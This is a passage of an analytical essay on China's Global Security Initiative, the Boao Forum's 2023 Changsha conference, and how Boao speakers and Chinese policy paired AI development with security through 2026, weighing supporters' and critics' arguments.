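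The closest thing to an explicit link came five months later, at a session on the GSI during the BFA's annual conference in March 2024. In *Implementing the Global Security Initiative to Build a World of Lasting Peace*, Vice Foreign Minister Chen Xiaodong (2024) greeted Tsang as chairman of the Changsha forum, then named the BFA among the places where countries should discuss the GSI.

Chen's list also included the Munich Security Conference and the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore, which are not branches of the GSI. So the speech shows that Chinese diplomats wanted to use the BFA to promote the initiative, and that the Changsha forum's chairman was welcome at such an event. It doesn't show that the GSI guided the 2023 conference, though that is a moderately plausible inference.

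### The case for pairing development with security

Supporters argue from Asia's history. In his March 2023 speech to the BFA's annual conference, *Following the Vision of a Community with a Shared Future for Mankind*, Premier Li Qiang (2023) called peace "the prerequisite for development". He argued that Asia could not have grown as it did over the past few decades without general peace and stability, and that chaos or war would destroy its prospects. He called on countries to put the GSI into practice.

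Zhao Kejin, a professor at Tsinghua University, gave a more theoretical defence in *全球安全倡议的创新性* (2022). Zhao argued that the traditional Western idea of security relies on armies and on being stronger than others. When one state arms itself, its neighbours feel threatened and arm too, and everyone may end up less safe. Scholars call this the security dilemma, and common security is meant as a way out of it.

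The initiative also had sympathisers outside the Chinese government. Ban Ki-moon called China's commitment to multilateralism "reassuring and encouraging" (Yang and Liu, 2023, *Security, development main focus for Boao guests*), although as chair of the BFA he is hardly a neutral observer.

Applied to AI, the argument is that poorer countries need both access and protection. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Yao (2026) wrote that these countries face costly technology, too little computing power, models that work badly in local languages, and regulators without the means to supervise AI. Yao warned that without help, they could remain suppliers of data and buyers of finished products, under rules that others wrote. Such a country gains little from safety rules for systems it can't afford, and cheap AI could harm it if it lacks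 competent regulators.

This is the strongest part of the Chinese position, and one can accept it without accepting the rest of the GSI. But the Changsha forum adds almost nothing to it. The AI sessions had no topic on access for poorer countries, and no reported speaker proposed a way to provide it. The forum's discussions of food, energy and supply chains better support the general claim that insecurity harms growth, which few people dispute.

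"Equal emphasis" is also in some tension with the word "prerequisite". According to Cao, the organisers at Changsha believed security was a prerequisite for economic development, much as Li Qiang had said of peace. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to allow a chatbot that would help small businesses but might spread rumours. Equal emphasis requires the regulator to weigh the benefit against the harm, while treating security as a prerequisite gives the regulator a reason to block the chatbot until the danger is gone. Neither the AI initiative nor the Changsha programme has a rule for such cases.

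### The critics' case

Critics of the GSI worry more about who defines security than about the pairing. Sheena Chestnut Greitens, an American political scientist who studies China's security policy, argues that the GSI promotes state control and Chinese policing norms abroad and weakens US alliances.

The Chinese government's own texts give this argument some support. In the concept paper, the ministry proposed a worldwide system for training police from developing countries, more exchanges between police academies, and 5,000 training places for security professionals over five years. Such training can help police catch drug traffickers, but it can also teach them to treat dissent as a threat to public order, and the concept paper has no safeguard against that. Yu, who supports the GSI, agrees with the critics that it carries a domestic doctrine abroad but disagrees with them about whether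 other countries should want it.

Chen's words also support the point about alliances. In March 2024, he praised a path that favours "dialogue, partnership and win-win over confrontation, alliance and zero-sum game". A government can also cite the principle of indivisible security against almost any defence pact, because almost all pacts make some neighbour feel less safe. This includes a pact that a small country joined out of fear of a larger one.

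Chen rejected this reading. He said the GSI targets no country, is open to Western governments and isn't a Chinese tool in geopolitical contests. He also said more than 100 countries and organisations had expressed support. Such endorsements require little of a government, though, and don't show that it has changed how it polices its people or whom it counts as an ally.

The events at Changsha slightly support the critics' view on policing. Tsang, the chairman, was a former police chief, and the session on police and companies also covered "grassroots social governance", the Chinese term for managing local communities. One guest was the head of the Sri Lankan parliament's committee on national security. But the police session was about building a "peaceful China", and the programme has nothing on training foreign officers, selling them surveillance technology, or US alliances. The forum shows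 that its organisers saw policing as a normal part of economic security, but it does not show that they exported Chinese methods.

### AI at Boao after 2023

The BFA's annual conferences continued to discuss AI, although there is no sign that they were following up on Changsha. In March 2024, the speakers included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who was then on a UN advisory body. Cheng (2024), in *Experts, execs stress responsible AI*, reported that Russell found competition in AI mostly healthy but called the idea of a zero-sum game a "huge mistake". He argued that if AI became both safe and more capable than people, it could produce unlimited wealth and there would be no need to compete for it. How to live safely with such technology was still an open question. Zeng said that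 neither the United States nor China would lead AI's development alone, and that it was more urgent to work together to make AI safer and more reliable.

Russell raised the problem of machines more capable than humans, which is not on the Changsha programme. His argument for cooperation also differs from the GSI's, because it depends on the technical point that unsafe AI would be bad for whoever built it and does not assume any particular view of sovereignty or alliances.

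Dong Zhihua, a counsellor at the Chinese foreign ministry, gave the official line the next day at a panel on AI governance. *Cooperation urged for AI governance* (Xu, 2024) quotes her repeating several of the AI initiative's demands, including equal rights for all countries and an end to exclusive groups. She also said that China would submit a UN resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. Christopher Thomas of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, took a similar view on access. He said that computing was so expensive that a few companies and other bodies controlled it, and that every country needed a way to build its own.

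In 2025 the annual conference had a panel called "AI: How to Strike a Balance between Application and Governance", a pairing similar to the one in Changsha. But much of the discussion that China Daily (2025) reported was about rivalry with the United States. The US government had just added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research institute, to its export restrictions. Zeng spoke again and said that nearly 200 countries and regions, rather than a handful, would decide AI's future. Other speakers predicted that the restrictions would push China to develop its own technology faster.

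By 2026 the emphasis had moved to using AI. China Daily's *Asia turns a new leaf in its AI ascent* (2026) is almost entirely about "AI+", China's policy of using AI across the economy, with examples from phones, warehouses and medicine. Yu Xiaohui, the head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, said that Asian countries could use China's open-source models to build their own in local languages. This corresponds to the half of the AI initiative that concerns access. The article has very little on risk, though a newspaper feature about Asia's rise in AI would naturally favour success stories.

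The pairing persisted more in government policy. In July 2025, China put forward a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. According to Yao, global AI governance has since been moving from principles towards institutions and projects. Yao also lists China's initiative on "AI+" cooperation, its revised safety framework, and its proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, all from the same period. The United Nations created a scientific panel of 40 experts, and governments met in Geneva in July 2026 for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

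Yao describes this period as a new stage of "equal emphasis on development and security". Yet the same report finds that since 2025 governments have promoted AI more strongly, while security has become somewhat less prominent. This may be a correction, if governments had worried too much about risk before. It could equally mean that the phrase remained in use while security got less attention.
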